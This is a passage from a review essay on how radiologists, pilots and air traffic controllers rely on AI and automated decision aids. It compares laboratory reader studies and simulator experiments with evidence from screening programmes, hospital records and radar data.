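3^0.26 × (1/3)^0.88 = 1.33 × 0.38 = about 0.51

which is a probability of about 34%. The radiologist has counted the shadow twice, and the AI has made the estimate worse. Giving the AI little weight limits the damage here.

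Now suppose the AI shows 1% because it has picked up a detail that the radiologist overlooked. Its odds are 1/99, which is 11 times lower than the starting odds of 1/9. All of this evidence is new, so the radiologist's odds should fall from 1/3 to 1/33, or about 3%. The estimated weights give

(1/11)^0.26 × (1/3)^0.88 = 0.54 × 0.38 = about 0.20

or a probability of about 17%. The AI has improved the estimate, but much less than it could have. The same radiologist has relied too much on a prediction that added nothing and too little on one that added a lot.

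The researchers had not registered this model in advance, and other rules might fit too. But the pattern it explains was observed directly in the experiment and remained when they changed how they defined a correct diagnosis. That pattern predicts that a hospital that gives its radiologists this kind of AI will see little change in average accuracy, with gains on clearly normal X-rays and losses on uncertain ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

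### Why the experiments disagree

The studies measured different things. Dratsch's main result covers only images with wrong advice, whereas Agarwal's average covers all of the AI's predictions. Radiologists could follow most wrong advice and still show no average change, if the AI helped them often enough elsewhere. The designs also differ in ways that could affect behaviour:

| Study | Readers | What the AI showed | Errors |
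|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | A category | Planted in 12 of 40 |
| Pesapane's experiment | 6 | A category | Planted in 30% |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | Marks on the scan | Natural, in half of the scans |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | Marks with scores | Natural, in 28 of 60 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 | Probabilities | Natural, not selected |

Radiologists can simply copy a category from the AI, but they have to turn a probability, such as 25%, into a decision. That extra step may be why Agarwal's participants made only partial use of the AI. Scores fall between the two and are easy to misread. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

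But radiologists can also reject plain labels. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to diagnose prostate cancer from 75 MRI scans, then showed them whether the AI predicted cancer. The radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 30% of the scans and changed their diagnosis in only 20.4% of these disagreements. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, still below the AI's 69.3%. In a second round, the radiologists learned how their performance compared with the AI's and saw its answer from the start. They agreed with it slightly more often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve on the scans common to both rounds.

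Chen's participants mostly kept their first answers, while Pesapane's often gave up correct ones, possibly because changing "no cancer" to "cancer" is a bigger step than moving a grade by one category. If so, radiologists in a clinic should accept small grading errors from the AI more often than incorrect advice that contradicts their own reading.

Planted errors can also fall on different kinds of images than natural errors do. Without AI, Taib's readers correctly cleared only 21% of the normal images on which the software had raised a false alarm, so these images were hard for people too. A natural error has less chance to do harm if the radiologist would have made the same mistake anyway. A planted error can fall on an easy image that the radiologist would probably have read correctly without AI, although the error may also be easier to spot there. The rate at which people follow planted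 errors therefore can't simply be taken as the rate at which a real system's errors will mislead them.

The error rate also matters. Software that is wrong on a third or half of the images gives radiologists many chances to become suspicious, even if nobody tells them the right answers. In a clinic where errors are rare, radiologists might check the software less and follow a larger share of its errors. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced colleagues used to good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Overreliance per error could then be worse in the clinic than in the laboratory, even if the total number of harmful errors was much lower.

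It also matters whether the AI marks too much or too little. A false mark shows the radiologist exactly where to look, and an expert can often dismiss it quickly. When the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has to search the whole image to find it. This may be why experienced readers coped with false marks in Kim's and Taib's studies but did badly in Taib's when the AI missed a cancer. Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers focus on reducing misses without adding marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on images with none.

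The evidence that novices defer more comes from small groups. The most experienced group had five radiologists in Dratsch's study, three in Kim's and two in Pesapane's. Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, and they cite a later analysis of it that found neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from AI. Both findings could be true if novices follow good and bad advice alike. Kim's least experienced readers found more aneurysms but also ordered more unnecessary scans, and these changes could offset each other in a single accuracy score.

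## What do radiologists do with AI in clinics and screening programmes?

Radiologists used decision aids long before current AI, and reader studies poorly predicted how the older software would perform. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on mammograms. American regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

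*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* is one of the reader studies that made CAD look promising. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 that had been read as normal in women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

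Fenton and colleagues then examined ordinary practice at 43 American sites, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the software was introduced. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* adds that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change. False alarms rose by 31% in practice, from 9.8% to 12.8% of healthy women, compared with 41% in the laboratory experiment, but the experiment's increase in cancers detected did not recur.

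*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) found no benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD) either. The data covered more than 625,000 mammograms and 271 radiologists, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Radiologists who read both with and without CAD were less sensitive with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 90% of cancers alone would find about 83% with CAD, though the interval allows anything from 72% to nearly 90%. Omission errors would produce this pattern in routine data, but CAD was not assigned at random, so the difference may have other causes.

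### Alarms that no radiologist had raised

Screening programmes have since tested newer AI on a much larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

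The German software has a "safety net" for the 1.5% of scans it rates most suspicious. It shows no alert until a radiologist has judged such a scan normal, then marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. The second radiologist might have caught a few of them, but the overall results suggest that most would have been missed without AI. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3).

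In the same counts, radiologists accepted 873 (43%) of the 2,029 alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, which is a rough measure of how often they followed wrong alerts. This is higher than the 33.9% in Pesapane's experiment, where radiologists also answered before seeing the AI's advice. But accepting an alert only sends the scan to a conference, and about one alert in 11 did lead to a cancer diagnosis, so asking colleagues to look again was hardly a mistake. The conferences then rejected 536 of the 873, so only 17% of the apparently wrong alerts ended in a recall. Reader studies usually leave out this second stage.

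In a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, AI read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. A later analysis, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, examined what happened when the radiologists discussed the 5,480 mammograms that at least one reader had flagged:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
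|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the number of cancers found for each kind of flag. Out of 1,000 women flagged only by AI, the radiologists recalled 46 and found about 10 cancers. Out of 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist, they recalled about three times as many women (142) but found half as many cancers (about five).

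The Swedish researchers call this "differential reliance" and suggest it may lead programmes to underestimate the benefit of AI. If they are right, the radiologists were underrelying on the AI, and perhaps overrelying on one another. But the 22% covers only the women the radiologists chose to recall. The radiologists may have picked out the few AI flags that looked like cancer on a second look, in which case recalling more women might have found hardly any more cancers. The researchers also acknowledge that AI may flag signs that are harder for a person to see. They plan to count the cancers that appear later among the women who were not recalled.

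A British study found almost the same recall rate. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Staff saw the AI's output only when it flagged a woman whom routine double reading had not recalled. This happened 1,345 times, and the reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

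The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of these scans, but they gave specific reasons for rejecting the flags. In 53.6% of the rejected cases, the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram, and in 30.2% it looked benign. They also found three of the 11 cancers in these quick reviews. They usually took longer when they recalled someone, which is consistent with dismissing the obvious false alarms quickly and thinking harder about the rest.

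Comparing the three programmes suggests why radiologists accept some alerts much more readily than others:

| | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD | GEMINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alerts that led to a recall | 24% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 38% | 22% | 20% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 alerts | 91 | About 10 | 8 |
| Alerts without a cancer diagnosis that led to a recall | 17% | 4% | 3% |

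The German radiologists followed more alerts, and their alerts seem to have been better. The number of cancers found can't prove this by itself, because radiologists find cancer only in women they recall. But if all the alerts had been equally good, recalling a larger share of the women should have brought in more doubtful cases and lowered the share with cancer. Instead, that share was highest in Germany. The German safety net was also much more selective, with alerts for 1.5% of scans, whereas the British AI raised an additional flag on 12.4%. (The German figures may be somewhat inflated, because the other radiologist had sometimes flagged the same scan.)

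If ScreenTrustCAD's follow-up shows that the discussions rejected many real cancers, these programmes will support Agarwal's experimental finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. They don't provide a single figure for how often wrong advice misleads radiologists. Radiologists followed between 3% and 43% of the apparently wrong alerts, depending on the programme and the stage of the decision, while the planted errors in Pesapane's experiment misled them about a third of the time. Workflow also affects recalls in general. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that adopted AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to the AI's threshold and how staff settle disagreements.

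### Scans that the AI calls normal

Experiments by Taib and colleagues suggest that the greater danger is in what the AI does not flag. PRAIM provides rare evidence on this from practice, because its software also tagged 57% of scans as normal. Radiologists using the AI viewer, which displays these tags, spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. They spent 99 seconds on scans in the safety net.

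The shorter time doesn't show that the tag made radiologists careless. Scans that look normal to the AI are probably easier for people too, so radiologists might read them faster even without the tag. The researchers could not check this because they had no way to measure reading times outside the AI viewer.

They did run the AI in the background on every scan, including those that both radiologists read with their usual software. This makes it possible to compare what radiologists found on normal-tagged scans with and without AI support. The rates below are unadjusted:

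| Scans tagged normal | With AI support | Without AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 scans | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 12.9 | 23.3 |

Radiologists with AI support found cancer at 55% of the rate of those without it. At the other group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The two groups found only 45 cancers in total, so the uncertainty around the 55% runs from about 30% to 100%, and chance alone could almost explain the difference. Taib's experiment gave nearly the same ratio for cancers that the AI missed, but with this much uncertainty the match could easily be a coincidence.

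There is also a serious bias in which scans were read in the AI viewer, because radiologists chose their software scan by scan and could see the normal tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had better zoom for much of the study and made it easier to show annotations to colleagues at a conference. As a result, the scans read without AI contained more cancers from the start.

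Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this in their main results, but not in the counts in the table. Looking only at normal-tagged scans removes only part of the problem, because although every scan has the same tag, the radiologists who rarely used the AI viewer may have been better at spotting subtle cancers or may have served women at higher risk. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a normal-tagged scan could also have switched to the usual software for a closer look before submitting the report, and the study would then have counted any cancer as found without AI.

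The other rows of the table fit this explanation better than they fit careless reading. Radiologists sent normal-tagged scans to conferences and recalled women slightly more often with AI support than without it. Both rates should have fallen if the tag had made radiologists stop looking. Biopsies were less common, which suggests that the scans read with AI contained fewer worrying findings. Still, the figures don't rule out omission errors, because radiologists could raise the same number of minor suspicions while overlooking a subtle cancer. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer, which would make any increase in such errors look smaller.

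Even if omission errors caused the whole gap, they would account for about one missed cancer per 10,000 normal-tagged scans, or roughly 16 in the AI group, compared with the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts. The gap is small because the AI seldom tagged a cancer as normal. Among women whose radiologists worked without AI, only 25 of the 1,202 cancers found were on normal-tagged scans, whereas the software missed 14 of 40 in Taib's test set. Overreliance can therefore be as strong as in the laboratory each time the AI misses a cancer, yet cause a screening programme to miss very few cancers.

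Some programmes no longer ask radiologists to read scans that the AI rates as low risk. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a Spanish study in which radiologists read only the remaining third or so of the mammograms. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For the low-risk scans, the AI made the decision instead of aiding a radiologist, so any cancer it missed was the system's error rather than overreliance in the sense used here.

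### Cancers found between screenings

The number of cancers radiologists find doesn't show how many they miss, so researchers also track interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports them for MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial that compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading in 105,915 women. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them.

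| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers than the comparison group, about 82 compared with 93, whereas widespread omission errors should have produced more. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI was not much worse but did not show that it reduced interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists achieved it even though AI had cut their reading workload by 44%.

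MASAI randomised which women had AI-supported reading, so it avoids the bias in PRAIM's counts. It is good evidence that the harm in Taib's experiment does not outweigh the benefits of AI in a programme like this one. It is weaker evidence that the harm doesn't occur, because extra detections among the cancers the AI marked could have hidden it in the totals.

The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told AuntMinnie that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's scans. They will compare how radiologists performed with and without AI support, separately for scans the AI rates as low risk and as high risk. This is the PRAIM comparison with random assignment. If radiologists with AI support find a smaller share of the cancers on low-risk scans, that would be much stronger evidence of omission errors. However, AI support in MASAI also meant that one radiologist read many scans that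 two would otherwise have read, so a lower detection rate might be due to the missing second reader rather than trust in the AI.

### Five years with an embolism detector

The radiologists in PRAIM were still learning to use the software during the study, and Eisemann and colleagues note that their behaviour might change as they got used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied such a change directly in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. Between 2019 and 2022, an American hospital system introduced software at eight sites to detect pulmonary embolism. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heatmap of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and has a grey indicator.

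At first, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Even the initial 30% is far below the rejection rates for drug alerts. The rate at which radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected stayed at 2% to 3% throughout.

The fall is the opposite of what one would expect from research on algorithm aversion. Radiologists had several years to see the AI make mistakes, yet they followed it more. The fall fits the laboratory claim that people monitor a steadily reliable aid less closely, but it would also fit radiologists getting better at telling good alerts from bad ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which happened, because their data include the AI's and the radiologist's conclusions but not whether the patient had a clot.

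An invented example shows the problem. Of every 100 scans that an AI flags, 88 have a clot and 12 do not. Radiologists reject 30 flags in the first year and 12 later on:

| | First year | Later, if they learned | Later, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags rejected (of 88) | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong flags rejected (of 12) | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| All flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Errors (correct flags rejected plus wrong flags accepted) | 22 | 4 | 20 |

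The hospital's records would contain only the third row, which is the same in both versions of the later period. In the first version, radiologists have learned to accept nearly all the correct flags and still catch the wrong ones. In the second, they have become more willing to accept any flag, and they now let through 10 of the 12 wrong ones. (They still make slightly fewer errors than in the first year, because most flags are correct.)

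Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that pressure from the hospital or fear of lawsuits may have led radiologists to agree with the AI. Radiologists in Kim's aneurysm experiment expressed a similar worry. Someone who follows a doubtful alert for legal reasons may not trust it at all, so this would be overreliance without automation bias.

The flags or the radiologists may also have changed. The vendor improved the interface during the study, though not the core function, and the group of radiologists changed from year to year. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% should by itself have added about two embolism diagnoses per 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate showed no clear change over the period, but it varied between 7% and 14%, so a two-point rise could be hard to see.

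Follow-up scans do not establish whether the AI or the radiologist was right. When radiologists had rejected an AI finding and the patient had another scan within 30 days, both the AI and the radiologist saw a clot on 30.8% of the second scans, and neither saw one on 65.4%. But clots can form or dissolve in that time, and doctors rescanned only 3.8% of all patients, presumably those who still worried them.

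Having experts re-read the disputed scans would help more. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* reports such a check on embolism software in 3,316 patients. Experts reviewed the 95 cases where the AI and the original report disagreed and concluded that radiologists had missed 60 embolisms, while the AI had missed 23 and raised two false alarms. If the software in the American hospitals was that accurate, the radiologists who rejected 30% of its findings were mostly underrelying on it, and the later fall in rejections was mostly an improvement. If it was much less accurate, the fall could be a sign of overreliance.

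None of these studies tested whether radiologists became worse at reading without AI, a loss of skill that researchers have looked for in endoscopy.

### Experience, shifts and individual habits

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI advice misled the least experienced radiologists most. The embolism data show no clear link between experience and agreement with the AI. Radiologists who had graduated from medical school at least 21 years earlier agreed with 80.6% of the AI's positive findings, compared with 87.2% for those who had graduated six to 10 years earlier. Neither the differences among the four experience groups nor the overall trend was statistically significant.

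This may not be a failure to replicate, because the embolism figures cover all the AI's positive findings, most of which were probably correct. If one finding in 10 was wrong, and novices followed wrong findings 26 percentage points more often than experts did, as in Dratsch's experiment, overall agreement would differ by only 2.6 points. In the embolism data, agreement fell by an estimated 0.18 points per year of experience, or about two points over a decade. That is in the predicted direction and close to the predicted size, but the estimate is too uncertain to count as support.

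The hospital data also leave out the people most like Dratsch's novices, who had read mammograms for an average of five months. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues credit each diagnosis to the senior radiologist who signed the report, even if a trainee wrote the first draft. If a trainee deferred to the AI and a supervisor corrected the mistake, the analysis would show only the corrected diagnosis.

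*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) analysed 185,044 reports from two Beijing hospitals and found that AI's effect on drafting time also did not differ significantly with a radiologist's rank. However, time saved is a poor measure of reliance, because a radiologist can speed up either by trusting the AI or by rejecting its false alarms more quickly.

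The laboratory claim that people rely more on AI when their workload is high is also not clearly supported. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of the AI's positive findings on day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night. This order fits the claim if night shifts are more tiring, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The shift is also a crude measure of workload, because some nights are quiet.

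Radiologists differed from one another much more than these groups did. Those at the 95th percentile of scepticism rejected about 65% of the AI's positive findings at the start, 30% in the second year and about half in the fifth, when the median radiologist rejected none. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then gone back to relying on their own judgement.

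Part of this spread is probably noise, because many radiologists read few of these scans and the AI flagged only about one in 10. A radiologist who tends to reject 15% of flags but sees only five in a year has a 44% chance of rejecting none, and would then appear to always accept the AI's findings. Women accepted 88.4% of positive findings and men 82.0%, the only difference found for a personal trait. This difference may also be noise, because it was one of many comparisons and only just reached statistical significance.

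The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's image of the suspected clot. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most often, at 90.9%. Agreement was about 81% both among those who hardly ever looked and among those who looked at nearly half of the images. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think that the radiologists who hardly ever looked may have been bypassing the AI, while those who looked at nearly half of the images may have been checking its evidence and finding reasons to reject it.

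Radiologists' statements about their own trust are a poor substitute for such records. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, while half said they trusted it when it agreed with them. Taken literally, these answers would mean that the AI almost never changed a diagnosis. Yet the German radiologists changed their minds after nearly half of the alerts they saw, even though they had already judged the scan normal.

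## Do pilots and air traffic controllers respond as simulator studies predict?

Aviation has used decision aids for decades, though most follow fixed rules instead of learning from data. A conflict alert, for example, projects the paths of two aircraft and goes off if they are about to pass too close together. Such aids may fail in more predictable ways than modern AI, but a pilot or controller still has to choose whether to act on a warning or check it first. Radar has also recorded what happened after a very large number of these warnings.

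Laboratory results ought to carry over better in aviation than in most fields, because the participants are often working pilots and a good simulator reproduces working conditions far more closely than a web survey does.

### A false fire warning

One of the best-known demonstrations of automation bias in professionals is a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*, in which pilots of aircraft with computerised displays flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today describes trials of this kind, in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that the aircraft had five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. During the flight the computer displayed a false fire warning,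 and almost all the pilots shut down an engine.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They knew the right procedure but didn't follow it, so pilots' own accounts are unreliable evidence of how they use an aid.

The test with the false fire warning had no comparison group without the warning system. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers that compared two kinds of checklist. In that study, 75% of crews whose checklists automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

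To test the prediction on real flights, researchers would need to count false fire warnings, including those where the crew checked the other indicators and continued the flight.

### False alarms in the control room

A different laboratory finding, the cry-wolf effect, points towards underreliance. As in alert fatigue, frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied less with alerts as the alerts became more prone to false alarms. According to the paper, real systems have many false alarms because designers usually set the alert threshold low, assuming that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

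If this effect carries over from simulators to air traffic control, controllers at centres with more false alerts should miss more of the true ones or respond to them later. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American en-route facilities, which handle aircraft cruising between airports. An alert counted as true if two aircraft really were about to come closer than the required distance.

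Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts, respond to them later, or let more aircraft get too close.

A journal version of the analysis, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 495 alerts. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across the centres, and controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres where that share was higher. But there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true ones. Careful controllers would also leave more alerts unanswered when more of them were false, just as careful doctors override more drug alerts when more of them are wrong.

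Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. Controllers watch the traffic on their own screens, so they can usually check what an alert is about and may already have noticed it. In many alarm experiments, participants are busy with another task and have much less reason to look at the raw information until the alarm sounds.

The exceptions support this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers were more likely to wait for the system to warn them (reliance in the narrow sense) but less likely to respond once it did (compliance). The cry-wolf effect might therefore reappear in jobs where people can't easily see the evidence behind an alert.

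With only five centres and about 260 true alerts, the comparison could miss a modest effect. The lowest false alert rate at any centre was also 28%. If that is already enough to make controllers less responsive, all five centres would be affected and comparing them would show no difference. The result is still good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect that grows with the false alarm rate, at least over this range.

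### The same kind of alerts, read as a danger

Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked at similar alerts and were much more worried. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, listened to recordings of what controllers said to pilots around the time of each alert. At five en-route centres, 62% of 231 conflict alerts got no response at all. Across these centres and the airport facilities in the study, 67% of the aircraft that did get a response got it before the alert. Taken together, the researchers estimated, as many as 87% of the en-route alerts told controllers nothing useful. The estimate matches a simple sum:

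62% with no response + (38% with a response × 67% already handled) = about 87%

This figure is far above the 47% that Wickens and colleagues found, largely because the two studies count different things. An alert can correctly warn that two aircraft are on course to pass too close together and still be useless because the controller has already noticed.

The FAA study also reports good reasons for not responding. About half of the aircraft involved in en-route conflict alerts (52%) had some special status, such as being military aircraft on exercises that controllers had arranged in advance. And 31% of the alerts lasted just one radar update, 12 seconds or less, which is too short for a controller to call the pilot and for the aircraft to turn.

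When the first instruction to change course came after a conflict alert, it typically came nearly 90 seconds later, which suggests that controllers deliberately waited to see how the situation would develop. Of the aircraft that got a response, more than 90% received a spoken warning about nearby traffic, and only about a third received a new course, height or speed. Wickens and colleagues looked for changes in the aircraft's path on radar, so they may have missed alerts that controllers answered only with a warning.

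Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless urged the FAA to make reducing unnecessary alerts a top priority, because such alerts could make controllers less sensitive to real ones. They based this argument on research in other fields, including a finding that when an alert is less than 70% reliable, professionals do better to ignore it and rely on their own judgement. They acknowledged that their own data do not establish how the unnecessary alerts affected controllers' performance. Wickens and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the alert rules did not need substantial changes.

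None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA's wider sample ended in an official "operational error", the term for aircraft getting closer than the rules allow. But the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 alerts. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no errors about a fifth of the time. Counting an alert as a nuisance because nobody responded and nothing went wrong can also hide a real lapse that ended safely by luck.

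Wickens and colleagues have more direct evidence on whether controllers ignored true alerts because they had seen too many false ones, and they did not find the laboratory effect. Their result does not establish the same for overridden medical alerts, because a doctor may not have noticed the danger before the warning appears. Alarm design could also matter. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months, or about one a day, and suggest that frequent false alerts might lead controllers to disregard other warnings as well if they all make the same sound.

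### When the aid says climb

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. When it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend, level off or keep within certain limits. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS is a decision aid, though one they are normally expected to obey. Pilots' responses to it in a simulator can therefore be compared directly with their responses in real airspace.

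In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), airline pilots flew a simulator in busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, with an air traffic controller directing their path. The researchers urged them to use their best judgement. How often the pilots complied depended greatly on how compliance was measured. On average, they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied for the whole duration in only 68% of the runs, which implies that in the other 32% they were out of compliance for an average of about 11% of the time (3.4 / 0.32).

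Compliance looks much worse in the radar data. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, used a year of recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They classed only 38% of first advisories as followed. A fuller report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), gives the same figure and explains how much it depends on the scoring.

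The report, published by the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, uses two methods. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed at a fixed time after the advisory, first at eight seconds. If the aircraft has reached the required speed, the pilot followed the advisory. If it hasn't, the response counts as too weak, or as opposite if the aircraft moved in the wrong direction. A response that overshoots the required speed counts as excessive.

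This is a demanding test. The standard assumption is that a pilot needs five seconds to react and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25g, or about eight feet per second every second. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The pilot needs

5 seconds to react + (25 / 8) seconds to accelerate = about 8.1 seconds

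so a pilot who does exactly what the designers assumed would narrowly fail at eight seconds. If the aircraft had been climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, the change would be twice as large and take about 11 seconds in all. (Radar delays work in the pilot's favour, because the recorded time of an advisory can be a few seconds late.)

Method B allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. A pilot who has begun to turn a climb into a descent as fast as expected gets credit even if the aircraft has not yet reached the final vertical speed. Method B is therefore closer to measuring whether the pilot was obeying TCAS than Method A, which measures whether the aircraft was doing what TCAS required at a given moment.

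The choice of time and threshold has a large effect even without Method B:

| Evidence | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (Pritchett and Fleming) | Share of the advisory's duration | 96.6% on average |
| Simulator (Pritchett and Fleming) | Compliance for the whole duration | 68% of runs |
| European radar, Method A | Required vertical speed at 8 seconds | 38% |
| European radar, Method A | Required vertical speed at 12 seconds | 55% |
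| European radar, Method A | Required vertical speed at 16 seconds | 58% |

The later figures leave out advisories that had already ended. Even with this smaller sample, the number of advisories followed rose from 391 at eight seconds to 482 at 12, so many pilots were complying a little late. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites Eurocontrol for a failure rate of more than 40%, which is closer to the 12-second result than to the eight-second one.

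It also seems wrong for a study of reliance to count an excessive response as a failure, because a pilot who is told to climb and climbs too fast has flown the manoeuvre badly but has not ignored the aid. With excessive responses included, 42% of pilots did at least what the advisory required at eight seconds, 66% at 12 and 78% at 16.

That last figure combines two very different groups. At 16 seconds, pilots had done at least what was required in 84% of 624 advisories to level off, but in only 31% of 81 advisories to climb or descend. Slow reactions therefore don't fully explain the low compliance with advisories to climb or descend, though many of these pilots did respond, but too weakly.

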